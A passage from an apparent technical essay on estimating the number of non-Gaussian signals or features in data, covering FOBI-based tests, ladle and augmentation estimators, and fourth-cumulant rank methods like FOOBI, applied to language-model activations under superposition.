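| | 4 (true) | 5.0 / 6.5 | 7.3 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 6.8 / 6.4 |
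| Three independent signals, p = 6 | 2 (too small) | 71.5 / 79.6 | 99.3 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 3 (true) | 2.4 / 5.1 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 3.6 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.1 |

A good test has high rejection rates in the "too small" rows and rates near 5% in the "true" rows. Both tests achieve this with enough samples, but on the clusters they need about 5,000, even though there are only six dimensions. With 500 samples, the asymptotic test rejected the count that was too small in only 4% of the data sets, so a researcher who relied on it would nearly always have undercounted. With 10,000 samples, it rejected that count in 99.9% of them. The bootstrap is mainly useful in small samples, where its rejection rate for the true count stays closer to the nominal 5%.

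Extra noise dimensions make the task harder. The companion paper's simulations have three signals: an exponential, a uniform and a chi-squared with two degrees of freedom. The chi-squared signal is a rescaled exponential, so those two have the same kurtosis, but the tests can still count both. With three noise dimensions and 500 samples, the asymptotic test that allows for dependent signals rejected the incorrect count of two in 72% of data sets. With twelve noise dimensions, it did so in only 4%, and it needed 5,000 samples to exceed 99%.

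The rule of thumb explains the drop. At N = 500, noise eigenvalues typically differ from p + 2 by about 0.5 in the smaller problem and 1.1 in the larger one, while the uniform signal's eigenvalue differs by only 1.2. Replacing the uniform distribution with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, excess kurtosis 6) raised the rejection rate with twelve noise dimensions and 1,000 samples from 15% to 76%. This is encouraging for rare features, whose kurtoses are far larger, but a language model has far more than fifteen dimensions.

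In the same fifteen-dimensional data with the uniform signal, the bootstrap that resamples each signal separately rejected the true dimension in 12% of data sets at N = 1,000, compared with 5% for the version that keeps the signals together. The companion paper recommends the more general versions to anyone who doubts that the signals are independent.

### Samples that depend on one another

The tests assume that the samples are independent of one another, though the signals need not be. Zhao, Matteson and colleagues (2021), in *Group linear non-Gaussian component analysis with applications to neuroimaging*, show that the tests can fail badly when this assumption is false. They simulated brain scans with 50 dimensions, of which 25 were signal, and treated the 1,089 pixels of each image as the samples. The noise was Gaussian but spatially smooth, so neighbouring pixels had similar values.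 Across 800 simulated subjects, the asymptotic test clearly overestimated the number of signal dimensions, and the bootstrap test classified almost all 50 dimensions as non-Gaussian.

When samples are correlated, the data contain less information than N independent samples would. The noise eigenvalues then vary more than the formula allows, and the test counts the extra variation as signal. The bootstrap has the same error because it fills the noise directions with independent draws.

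Zhao and colleagues avoid this by generating artificial noise with the same spatial correlation as the data. They run FOBI on that noise, record the largest kurtosis, and count a component of the real data as signal only if its kurtosis exceeds what such noise produces by chance. Their most common estimate was the correct 25, though the method often undercounted. On real scans from six children, it estimated between 38 and 89 signal dimensions out of 128 or 156. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent samples either, so a count that assumes independence could be too high on a language model's activations.

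### Signals that the tests miss

The tests detect a signal only if its eigenvalue differs from p + 2. An on/off feature active about 21% or 79% of the time has zero excess kurtosis, so if it is independent of the other signals, the tests count it as noise no matter how much data is available. Features active at nearby frequencies take many samples to detect, because their excess kurtosis is close to zero. For example, it is within 0.5 of zero for any feature active between about 19% and 24% of the time.

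Radojicic and Nordhausen built a test case around this blind spot. One of its three signals is a mixture of two equally wide Gaussian clusters, with 21.1% of the points in the smaller one. The clusters are far enough apart to be obvious in a histogram, but the signal's excess kurtosis is zero. The FOBI bootstrap test rejected the incorrect count of 2 in 7.6% of data sets at N = 500 and 6.4% at N = 4,000, barely above the 5% expected if 2 were correct.

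Dependence among signals can create further blind spots. For uncorrelated signals with unit variance, a signal's diagonal entry in the FOBI matrix is

$$p + 2 + \kappa_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\big(\mathbb{E}[s_i^2 s_j^2] - 1\big).$$

If the signals are independent, the sum is zero. If two signals are never active together, their term in the sum is −1, which can cancel the kurtosis. Suppose $s_1$ is ±2 on a quarter of the samples and $s_2$ is ±√15 on one sample in 15, with both signs equally likely and the two signals never active at once. Then $s_1$ has an excess kurtosis of 1, but its eigenvalue is exactly p + 2, so the test finds one signal instead of two. Nordhausen and colleagues assume that no direction in the signal space has zero excess kurtosis. A short calculation shows that this example satisfies their assumption, so the assumption isn't quite sufficient when signals are dependent. The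 test requires the signal eigenvalues themselves to differ from p + 2.

Even without exact cancellation, dependence can remove most of the contrast that makes rare features easy to detect. Suppose every text has exactly one of 100 equally common topics, and the activations represent each topic by an on/off feature. Each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Together the features span 99 dimensions, because any 99 of them determine the last. After whitening, the part of each sample that encodes the topic has the same length for every topic, so it adds the same amount to the squared-length weight whichever topic is present. All 99 eigenvalues equal p, which is 2 below the Gaussian value. With enough data the test would still return 99, but it would have to detect deviations of 2 instead of 95.

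### Other pairs of matrices

FOBI's covariance matrix and length-weighted matrix are both scatter matrices, which describe how the data spread out. Radojicic and Nordhausen generalise the test to any two scatter matrices. Their test whitens the data with the first matrix, computes the second from the whitened data, and examines its eigenvalues as before.

Radojicic and Nordhausen got the best results from a pair of robust matrices, a Cauchy-type and a Huber-type estimator, both of which give long vectors less weight. On the data with the hidden cluster signal, this pair rejected the answer 2 in 94% of data sets at N = 500 and in virtually all of them from N = 1,000. It was also much less sensitive to outliers. In another simulation, they shifted 0.5% of the samples by 10 units in every coordinate. At N = 4,000, FOBI's rejection rate for the too-small dimension fell from 99% to 71%, and its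 rejection rate for the true dimension rose from 6% to 16%. The robust pair's rates stayed at 100% and about 6%.

The main drawback of using an arbitrary pair of matrices is that the eigenvalue shared by the Gaussian noise directions is no longer known, because it depends on the matrices and on the signals. The general test therefore finds the p − k eigenvalues that lie closest together and uses their variance as its statistic. This works only if the noise has more dimensions than any group of signals that share an eigenvalue. If a model's activations had 50 noise dimensions and 200 independent, equally rare features, the test could count the features as noise. FOBI avoids this problem because it compares every eigenvalue with the known value p + 2.

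Other pairs also miss any signal that has the same eigenvalue as the noise. But different pairs generally miss different signals, so a disagreement between two pairs could reveal a signal that one of them missed.

### The ladle estimator

All of these tests use only eigenvalues. The eigenvectors contain information as well, because sampling error can turn them freely among directions with equal eigenvalues. Luo and Li (2016), in *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, use both. For FOBI, they start from the matrix

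$$M = \big(R - (p+2)I\big)^2,$$

whose eigenvalues are the squared distances of R's eigenvalues from p + 2. With unlimited data, the noise directions have eigenvalue zero, so the signal dimension is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, or the rank of M.

Luo and Li sort the eigenvalues of M from largest to smallest and draw bootstrap samples from the data. For each k, they measure how much the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors changes from one bootstrap sample to another. If $B_k$ holds the first k eigenvectors from the data and $B_k^*$ those from a bootstrap sample, the change is

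$$1 - \big|\det(B_k^{\top}B_k^*)\big|,$$

which is 0 if the two spaces coincide and 1 if some direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other. Averaging over bootstrap samples gives f(k). At the true dimension q, f(k) is small, because the signal space is well defined even if several signals have the same kurtosis. At q + 1 it jumps, because the extra eigenvector is an arbitrary noise direction. The estimate of q is the k that minimises

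$$g(k) = \frac{f(k)}{1+\sum_i f(i)} + \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{1+\sum_i \lambda_{i+1}},$$

where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue of M that k leaves out. Below q, the second term is large because k leaves out a signal. Above q, the first term is large. A plot of g(k) often looks like a ladle, which gives the method its name.

The ladle estimator needs no significance level and no formula for the distribution of the eigenvalues, and Luo and Li prove that it is consistent. With two exponential signals, eight noise dimensions and 500 samples, it gave the correct count in 90% of 1,000 simulated data sets. When the number of dimensions p is above ten, they recommend searching only for counts up to p/log p, which is 144 for p = 1,000. They consider this range sufficient for most applications, but if a network uses most of its dimensions for features, its feature count would fall outside the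 range.

### Adding artificial noise

In *On order determination by predictor augmentation* (2021), Luo and Li later replaced the bootstrap with a simpler method. They append r artificial coordinates of Gaussian noise to every sample and run FOBI on the p + r coordinates. The real noise directions and the artificial ones have the same eigenvalue, so the noise eigenvectors mix the two and have substantial weight on the artificial coordinates, while the signal eigenvectors have almost none. The weight on the artificial coordinates therefore jumps just after the last signal eigenvector in the sorted list.

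To reduce the effect of chance, Luo and Li repeat this with fresh artificial noise, ten times in their simulations, and average the results. If $w_i$ is the average squared length of the artificial part of the i-th eigenvector, the estimate is the k that minimises

$$\Phi(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i + \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}\lambda_i}.$$

The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of artificial coordinates, r. In a simulation with two exponential signals, ten dimensions and 500 samples, the estimate was right in 86% of data sets with one artificial coordinate, 95% when r was roughly a tenth or a fifth of p, and 69% when r equalled p. The ladle estimator was right in 90%. Luo and Li prove consistency when p grows along with N, but only if the signal dimension stays fixed. That assumption is questionable for a network, which may use extra width to represent more features.

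*Order Determination for Tensor-valued Observations Using Data Augmentation* (2022) extends both estimators to multi-way arrays and notes that the ladle has the clear advantage of not requiring an estimate of the noise variance. This matters in principal component analysis, where the artificial noise has to match the real noise in size. FOBI doesn't need the estimate because whitening already gives every direction unit variance.

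For activations, the more important difference is that the augmentation estimator can return p, whereas the ladle search stops at p − 1 or earlier and so always leaves at least one dimension for noise. The artificial coordinates provide noise for comparison even when the data contain none. If every real dimension carries signal, Φ(k) reaches its minimum at k = p.

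## What do the tests return when features outnumber dimensions?

The derivation of FOBI's eigenvalues used whitening to turn the mixing matrix into a rotation, which requires as many sources as dimensions. With more features than dimensions, the FOBI matrix R takes a different form, which determines what the tests return. The papers on the tests don't cover this case, so the formulas and numbers in this section are new calculations unless a source is named. They assume independent features and unlimited data.

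### The FOBI matrix under superposition

Start again from x = As, with p rows and m columns in A, and scale every feature to mean zero and variance one. Whitening gives

$$y = (AA^{\top})^{-1/2}A\,s = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j w_j,$$

where the vector $w_j$ is the direction of feature j in whitened space. Since y has unit variance in every direction and no correlations, the outer products of these vectors must add up to the identity:

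$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j w_j^{\top} = I.$$

If m = p, the $w_j$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If m is larger, they overlap and are shorter. Taking the trace of both sides shows that their squared lengths sum to p, so the average squared length is p/m.

The squared length $\|w_j\|^2$ is also the largest share of feature j's variance that any linear readout can explain. In the colour plane, this share is 2/3. Shi and colleagues define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, and report that capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions. In whitened coordinates, a feature's capacity is exactly $\|w_j\|^2$, and the capacities sum to exactly p.

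To get R, we need the fourth moments of y. For whitened Gaussian data, R is (p + 2)I. For other data with mean zero, each fourth moment also contains a fourth cumulant. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give the cumulants for a mixture of any number of independent sources. In whitened space, the fourth cumulant of coordinates c, d, g and h is

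$$\sum_j \kappa_j\, w_{jc}\,w_{jd}\,w_{jg}\,w_{jh},$$

where $\kappa_j$ is the excess kurtosis of feature j. The weight $\|y\|^2$ in the FOBI matrix sets d equal to c and sums over c, which turns the first two factors into $\|w_j\|^2$. Therefore

$$R = (p+2)\,I + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \kappa_j\,\|w_j\|^2\, w_j w_j^{\top}.$$

When m = p, the squared lengths are 1 and the eigenvalues are again p + 2 + κ_j. In the smallest case of superposition, an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is $s_1 - s_2$. Here p = 1 and each squared length is 1/2. If both features have excess kurtosis κ, the formula gives R = 3 + κ/2. A direct calculation agrees, because the fourth cumulant of $s_1 - s_2$ is 2κ and its variance is 2, so its excess kurtosis is 2κ/4 = κ/2.

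### Why the count stops at p

In a direction given by a unit vector u, the value of R is

$$u^{\top}Ru = p + 2 + \sum_j \kappa_j\,\|w_j\|^2\,(w_j\cdot u)^2.$$

If every feature has positive excess kurtosis, no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if u is perpendicular to every $w_j$. No such u exists when the feature directions span the space, so every eigenvalue of R exceeds p + 2. The tests check for eigenvalues equal to p + 2, so with enough data they reject every signal dimension from 0 to p − 1, which leaves p as the estimate.

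The tests do work when, for example, a layer has 768 dimensions and 300 rare, independent features with linearly independent directions, and the rest of the activation is Gaussian noise. The noise has no fourth cumulant, so it adds nothing to the sum. The 300 terms leave 468 dimensions untouched, in which the eigenvalue is exactly 770, and the tests return 300. With 700 features, they would return 700. The count can't exceed 768, however, so they would return 768 even if the layer had a million features. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, point out that some more elaborate methods have the same ceiling, because they need the feature directions to be linearly independent.

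The tests count occupied dimensions, and the features occupy all p of them, so this result is correct. It is also a lower bound on m. If the additive model holds, a result of 500 for a 768-dimensional layer would mean that the layer has at least 500 features. A result of 768 would mean at least 768 features, which is consistent with no superposition.

Features with negative excess kurtosis complicate this slightly. An on/off feature active on half of all tokens has an excess kurtosis of −2, so it lowers R along its direction. But a feature active on one token in 100 has an excess kurtosis of 95, so offsetting it would take about 48 of the common features with the same direction and length as the rare one. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and it would make the count smaller than p, which is even further from m.

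### The colour plane

The three colour directions at 120 degrees are simple enough to work through completely. For these directions, $AA^{\top}$ is 3/2 times the identity, as Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, also find for a triangle of features that represent rock, paper and scissors. Whitening therefore only shrinks the three vectors, to a squared length of 2/3. If all three features have excess kurtosis κ, then

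$$R = 4I + \tfrac{2}{3}\kappa\sum_{j=1}^{3} w_j w_j^{\top} = \big(4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\kappa\big)\,I.$$

When each colour is present on one token in 100, both eigenvalues are about 67.3, far above the Gaussian value of 4. The tests return 2, but the true number of features is 3.

*Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace* suggests that the variance of the supposed noise eigenvalues could also serve as a test statistic by itself. In the colour plane the two eigenvalues are equal, so their variance is zero, and a consistent estimator based on that variance alone would return 0 signals.

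R also gives no information about the colours' directions, because every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. FOBI fails similarly with two equally kurtotic sources, but here unequal kurtoses wouldn't solve the problem. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, so they can't match directions that overlap. If red had a higher kurtosis than green and blue, the first eigenvector would point along red, but the second would have to be perpendicular to red, and neither green nor blue is.

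Such even arrangements may be common. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in a standard toy model of superposition, features that use up all the available capacity form *tight frames*, which are sets of vectors whose outer products sum to a multiple of the identity on the subspace they share. If the features in such a subspace also have equal lengths and kurtoses, R is constant on it and FOBI can't tell its directions apart.

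Kurtosis itself doesn't help in the colour plane either. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study independent, identically distributed sources along q equally spaced directions in a plane. For q = 3, these directions lie on the same three lines as the colours. They show that for three or more sources, each with excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtosis is 3κ/(2q) in every direction (κ/2 for three sources), so a search for the most kurtotic direction would not identify the source directions.

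The data still determine the three directions. Wang and Seigal cite a theorem that if no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, the distribution of x determines the mixing matrix up to the order and scale of its columns. For the colours, third moments are enough, but FOBI doesn't use them. The skewness of the data at an angle θ from red is proportional to cos 3θ, so it peaks at exactly the three colour directions. The theorem doesn't cover two features that point in opposite directions, like the pair in one dimension. No method could tell from the activations alone that $s_1 - s_2$ is two features instead of one.

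Finding the directions can also take an impractical amount of data, even when the distribution determines them in principle. Xiao and colleagues study symmetric sources, which have no skewness. With ten such sources, each with excess kurtosis 4, an estimator given everything except the overall rotation would still need at least about 60 million samples to find that rotation to within 4.5 degrees with 75% reliability.

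### Does the size of the shift reveal m?

The tests only ask whether each eigenvalue differs from p + 2, but the size of the difference, which I will write as the *shift*, might contain more information. Suppose that all features have the same excess kurtosis κ and the same squared length, p/m. Then R is a multiple of the identity and

$$\text{shift} = \kappa\,\frac{p}{m}.$$

This appears to depend on m. But if L on/off features are active at once on average, each one is active on a fraction L/m of tokens, so its kurtosis is about m/L. The two factors of m cancel, and the shift is about p/L. Using the exact kurtosis of an on/off feature,

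$$\text{shift} = \frac{p}{L(1-L/m)} - \frac{6p}{m} \approx \frac{p}{L} - \frac{5p}{m}.$$

The activation vectors of the language model GPT-2 Small, for example, have 768 dimensions. The table gives the shift above 770 for different values of m and L.

| Features, m | L = 25 | L = 50 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30.3 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| 24,576 | 30.6 | 15.2 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.7 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
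| 1,000,000 | 30.7 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

Multiplying the number of features by 100 changes the shift by 1% to 5%, while doubling L halves it. Inferring m from the shift would require knowing L very precisely, because 10,000 features with 50 active at once give the same shift as 100,000 features with 51.2 active at once. We can't even tell from the shift whether there is superposition. If the layer had only 768 features, with 38 active at once, the shift would be 15.3, nearly the same as for 24,576 features with 50 active.

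The lengths of the whitened vectors explain why L matters and m doesn't. The trace of R is the average of $\|y\|^4$, and the average of $\|y\|^2$ is p. It follows that for any whitened data,

$$\text{average shift} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\|y\|^2)}{p} - 2.$$

The average shift measures only how much the squared length varies from token to token. Each active feature adds about p/L to the squared length. The number of active features averages L, with a standard deviation of about √L (7 if L is 50). This variation contributes L(p/L)² = p²/L to the variance of the squared length, and chance overlaps between active features contribute about 2p. Dividing the total by p and subtracting 2 leaves a shift of about p/L. Increasing the total number of features doesn't change the shift if the same number are active on a typical token. If every token had exactly 50 active features, the shift would almost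 disappear, however many features there were.

The average shift is still about p/L for any mixture of rare and common features, as long as all the features are equally strong when active and their directions are spread evenly.

The shift isn't a clean measure of L either, because it also depends on the values that features take when they are on. If v is the value of an active feature, the shift is about

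$$\frac{p}{L}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[v^4]}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]^2}.$$

The second factor is 1 if v is constant, 3 if v is Gaussian with mean zero and 6 if v is exponential. In a 768-dimensional layer, a shift of 15.4 could therefore come from 50, 150 or 300 active features, respectively. Xiao and colleagues use the average of the fourth power of the length for a related purpose. In their model this average is 8 + 4κ/q, where κ is the sources' kurtosis and q is the number of sources. It can be solved for κ if q is known, but gives only the ratio κ/q if neither is known.

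If the feature directions are random instead of perfectly even, the eigenvalues differ slightly from one another. For equally rare and equally strong features, the standard deviation of the eigenvalues is about (p/L)√(2/m), which depends on the number of features, m. With L = 50, it is about 0.2 for 10,000 features and 0.07 for 100,000. But differences among the features also widen the spread. If the kurtoses of 100,000 features had a standard deviation equal to half their mean, the eigenvalues would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and an estimate of m that ignored the differences in kurtosis would be far below 10,000.

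### Feature directions and random directions

By the earlier rule for blends, the excess kurtosis of the activations in a direction u is

$$\sum_j \kappa_j\,(w_j\cdot u)^4.$$

I use p = 768, L = 50 and m = 24,576 to calculate how strongly one feature shows up along its own direction in the equal-feature model. This value of m is the number of directions in a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia's *6-res-jb*.

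Each feature is active on about one token in 492 and has an excess kurtosis of 487. But along its own direction, it accounts for only p/m = 1/32 of the variance, and the rest comes from other features that overlap with it. The fourth-power rule multiplies the feature's kurtosis by the square of that share, which gives 487/1,024 = 0.48. The other 24,575 features together add about 0.06 if their directions are random. The total excess kurtosis along that direction is about 0.53, roughly a thousandth of the feature's own.

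Along a random direction, no feature stands out. The average excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{3\kappa p}{m(p+2)} \approx \frac{3}{L},$$

which is about 0.06. This is the central limit effect: a sum of many small, independent contributions is close to Gaussian even if each contribution is far from it. Along the feature's own direction, one contribution is much larger than the others, so the sum is less Gaussian.

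Projections of high-dimensional data can look Gaussian even without independent features. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) discusses a theorem on this by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. Roughly, if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian, whatever other structure the data has. Whitened activations don't fully meet the length condition, since they are longer on tokens with more active features, and this accounts for the remaining 0.06. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes the more general result that most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

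The average excess kurtosis over all directions is exactly 3/(p + 2) times the average shift. Measuring kurtosis along random directions therefore gives the same information about m as averaging the eigenvalues of R. Kurtosis along the feature directions behaves differently. The following values are for p = 768 and L = 50.

| Features, m | Along a feature's own direction | Along a random direction |
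|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| 24,576 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A feature contributes about p²/(Lm) to the excess kurtosis along its direction, so its contribution falls as the number of features, m, rises. The contribution equals the random background of 3/L when m is p²/3, or about 197,000 features in 768 dimensions. With many more features than that, a feature's direction has barely more excess kurtosis than a random one. Liu and Han found that in real models, the excess kurtosis of SAE directions falls between that of random directions and that of ICA directions.

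If we knew the feature directions and L, we could measure the kurtosis along those directions and solve for m. FOBI can't supply the directions because every direction in this model is an eigenvector of R, and an arbitrary one has a kurtosis of only about 0.06. In 768 dimensions there are 14.6 billion distinct fourth cumulants, which FOBI adds up into a matrix with 295,296 distinct entries. This summing loses the information about individual feature directions that the full set of cumulants contains.

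## Can the full set of fourth-order statistics count more features than dimensions?

FOBI's count stops at p because FOBI adds up the fourth cumulants into one p × p matrix. JADE skips that addition and keeps p² separate matrices $C_{cd}$, one for each pair of coordinates. If the features are independent, these matrices are, in whitened coordinates,

$$C_{cd}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\kappa_j\,w_{jc}\,w_{jd}\;w_jw_j^{\top}.$$

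These matrices are all weighted sums of the same m matrices $w_jw_j^{\top}$, so the number of them that are linearly independent can equal m, even when m is larger than p. The worked examples and resource estimates below are new calculations except where I cite a source.

### Counting by rank

The count comes from the rank of a p² × p² matrix, K, whose rows are the matrices $C_{cd}$, each written out as p² numbers. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and it can't exceed m. It equals m if every feature has nonzero excess kurtosis and the matrices $w_jw_j^{\top}$ are linearly independent.

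A symmetric p × p matrix has only p(p+1)/2 free entries, so at most that many of the $w_jw_j^{\top}$ can be linearly independent (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019, *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*). In 768 dimensions, this limit is 295,296. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, state that the rank equals the number of sources up to this limit if the directions are generic, which excludes only special arrangements that a random draw would hit with probability zero.

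The colour plane is small enough to check by hand. If red, green and blue each have excess kurtosis κ, then

$$K=\frac{\kappa}{6}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2). The eigenvalues are 2κ/3, κ/3, κ/3 and 0, so the rank is 3. This is the correct number of colours, where FOBI returns 2. A fourth colour would leave the rank at 3, because that is the ceiling for a plane.

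The rank has other advantages over FOBI. Features can have equal kurtosis without lowering the rank, and common features with negative kurtosis can't cancel rare ones as long as the $w_jw_j^{\top}$ are linearly independent. Gaussian noise adds nothing to K.

However, a network's feature directions may not be generic. Two features that point in opposite directions have the same $w_jw_j^{\top}$ up to scale and count as one. Regular arrangements can also lower the rank. Suppose a 768-dimensional layer has five features in each of 384 perpendicular planes, arranged as a regular pentagon. It would have 1,920 features, but each plane can add at most 3 to the rank, so the count would be 1,152.

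### FOOBI and FOBIUM

De Lathauwer and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it FOOBI, for fourth-order-only blind identification. It works as follows:

1. Estimate K and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of sources, m.
2. Reshape each of the m corresponding eigenvectors into a p × p matrix. Together these matrices span the same space as the $w_jw_j^{\top}$, but each is usually a blend of several.
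3. Find the combinations of them that have rank one, which means that every 2 × 2 subdeterminant is zero. FOOBI does this by solving a set of linear equations for m auxiliary matrices. The eigenvectors that those matrices share give the weights of the combinations.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of each rank-one matrix as the direction of one source.

The recovered directions need not be perpendicular, unlike FOBI's eigenvectors. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes this ability to identify non-orthogonal components as a main attraction of tensor methods, which work with arrays that have more than two indices.

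Step 3 allows fewer sources than step 1, though its limit still grows roughly with p². A variant, FOOBI-2, allows more. De Lathauwer and colleagues tested the algorithms on small problems, such as four radio antennas with five or six sources. In their largest test, with 18 channels and 25 sources, they added noise to exact cumulants instead of estimating the cumulants from samples.

The original proof that FOOBI works for generic directions relies on a false lemma. Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022) give a counterexample in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, along with a different proof that covers up to a constant multiple of p² sources. They believe the algorithm itself is correct. The count in step 1 doesn't depend on the lemma.

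Sampling error is a bigger concern for counting. In a finite sample, the eigenvalues of K that should be zero are merely small, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The FOBI tests include a formula for how much noise eigenvalues vary, but FOOBI has no comparable test. Goyal and colleagues observe that the analysis of FOOBI covers only exact cumulants, and *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (2022) reports no formal analysis of FOOBI under arbitrary perturbations. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) describes a version that tolerates noise, but it deals more with recovering directions than with choosing m.

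In the earlier equal-feature model with p = 768, 24,576 features and 50 active at once, one eigenvalue of K is about 15, the other 24,575 nonzero eigenvalues average about 0.48, and the remaining 565,248 are zero. An accurate count needs estimation errors small enough that these small nonzero eigenvalues can be told apart from the zeros.

In *Fourth-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures of Sources (FOBIUM)*, Ferréol, Albera and Chevalier (2005) developed a method for radio surveillance that also begins with the eigenvalues of K. FOBIUM estimates the number of sources with what they call a classical detection test. To find the directions, it computes further cumulant matrices between the signal and time-delayed copies, and looks for the rotation that makes all of them diagonal. This requires every two sources to have different fourth-order patterns over time, and all kurtoses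 to have the same sign.

Text has an order too, so one could try FOBIUM on activations. A feature for "this text is French" stays on for many tokens, while a feature for a particular word switches off at once. But many word features would probably have nearly the same pattern over time, and the delays don't raise the maximum number of features the method can count.

The simulations of Ferréol and colleagues also show that a regular arrangement of directions can reduce how many sources are identifiable. Three antennas in a circle can handle up to seven sources, while three in a straight line can handle only five. With six sources, FOBIUM identified all of them using the circle but identified some poorly using the line, even with a lot of data.

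### What the computation costs

K repeats itself, since the pair (c, d) gives the same row as (d, c). Removing the duplicates leaves p(p+1)/2 rows and columns.

| | p = 768 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible count | 295,296 | 8,390,656 |
| Storage for K in 32-bit numbers | 349 GB | 282 TB |
| Storage for the distinct cumulants alone | 58 GB | 47 TB |
| Multiplications to find the eigenvalues, roughly | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

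At p = 768, a small cluster could do this. At p = 4,096, storage alone makes the direct approach impractical for most researchers.

Finding the feature directions with FOOBI takes far more memory and time than counting the features. According to Podosinnikova and colleagues, for m features in p dimensions, FOOBI's memory use grows as p⁴m² and its running time includes a term in m⁶. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ numbers to store and 2 × 10²⁶ operations. They could not run FOOBI even on image patches of 7 × 7 pixels with 150 components.

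Their own algorithm, OverICA, handled 6.76 million of these patches in about two hours on a laptop. It avoids building K by computing covariance matrices after reweighting the samples in many random ways. Each matrix is again a weighted sum of the $a_ja_j^{\top}$, where $a_j$ is the direction of feature j before whitening. OverICA takes the number of sources as an input, but with exact data one could read that number from the dimension of the space that the matrices span. This would need more reweightings than there are features. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the matrices would take up about 29 GB.

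Third cumulants need less memory, 1.8 GB for p = 768, and rare on/off features have nonzero third cumulants because they are strongly skewed. But fewer features can be recovered from a third-order array than from a fourth-order one. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) proves that its method works for up to nearly 2p generic components, or about 1,500 here, and that no method of the same type can exceed 2p. If the directions are random, a stronger assumption than generic, known algorithms can recover roughly p^(3/2) components, or about 21,000.

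### Projecting to fewer dimensions

Another way to make K smaller is to project every activation vector onto r directions, with r smaller than p, and count the features there. The additive model still holds after the projection, with the same m features along m projected directions. With unlimited data and generic directions, the rank is therefore still m if m is at most r(r+1)/2. For 24,576 features, 222 dimensions would be enough, and K would shrink from 349 GB to 2.5 GB.

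The projection narrows the margin between signal and noise. The features now share fewer dimensions, so each accounts for less of the variance in its own direction, and the matrices $w_jw_j^{\top}$ become closer to linearly dependent. *The More, the Merrier* (2013) quotes a bound for ICA with more sources than dimensions in which the number of samples grows with a power of 1/σ, where σ measures how close such matrices are to dependence.

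For random directions, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K in the equal-feature model:

| Dimensions kept | Ceiling | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 295,296 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 45,150 | 0.005 |
| 222 | 24,753 | 0.0000005 |

Going from 768 to 300 dimensions cuts the weakest signal by a factor of nearly 50. The sampling noise in K also falls, but only by a factor of about 2.6. The choice of subspace also matters, because the directions of largest variance may miss features that are weak in those directions, whereas a random subspace treats all directions alike.

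Projection offers a useful check, because a count that levels off while the ceiling keeps rising is much more credible than one that always equals the ceiling. In the same model, the rank would equal the ceiling at 100, 150 and 200 dimensions (5,050, 11,325 and 20,100), then stay at 24,576 for both 250 and 300 dimensions.

### Dependent features

The rank argument relies heavily on independence. In general, the cumulant matrices are

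$$C_{cd}=\sum_{i,j,k,l}\mathrm{cum}(s_i,s_j,s_k,s_l)\;w_{ic}\,w_{jd}\;w_kw_l^{\top}.$$

Ferréol and colleagues start from an equivalent formula and assume independence, which removes every term except those with i = j = k = l. If features depend on one another, the remaining cross-cumulants add matrices of the form $w_kw_l^{\top}+w_lw_k^{\top}$, which don't correspond to any single feature.

Consider two uncorrelated features in two dimensions, each along its own axis, with excess kurtoses $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. Suppose that they tend to be large at the same time, so that $c=\mathbb{E}[s_1^2s_2^2]-1$ is positive, and that the other cross-cumulants are zero. Then

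$$K=\begin{pmatrix}\kappa_1&0&0&c\\0&c&c&0\\0&c&c&0\\c&0&0&\kappa_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 3 unless $c^2=\kappa_1\kappa_2$, so two features count as three.

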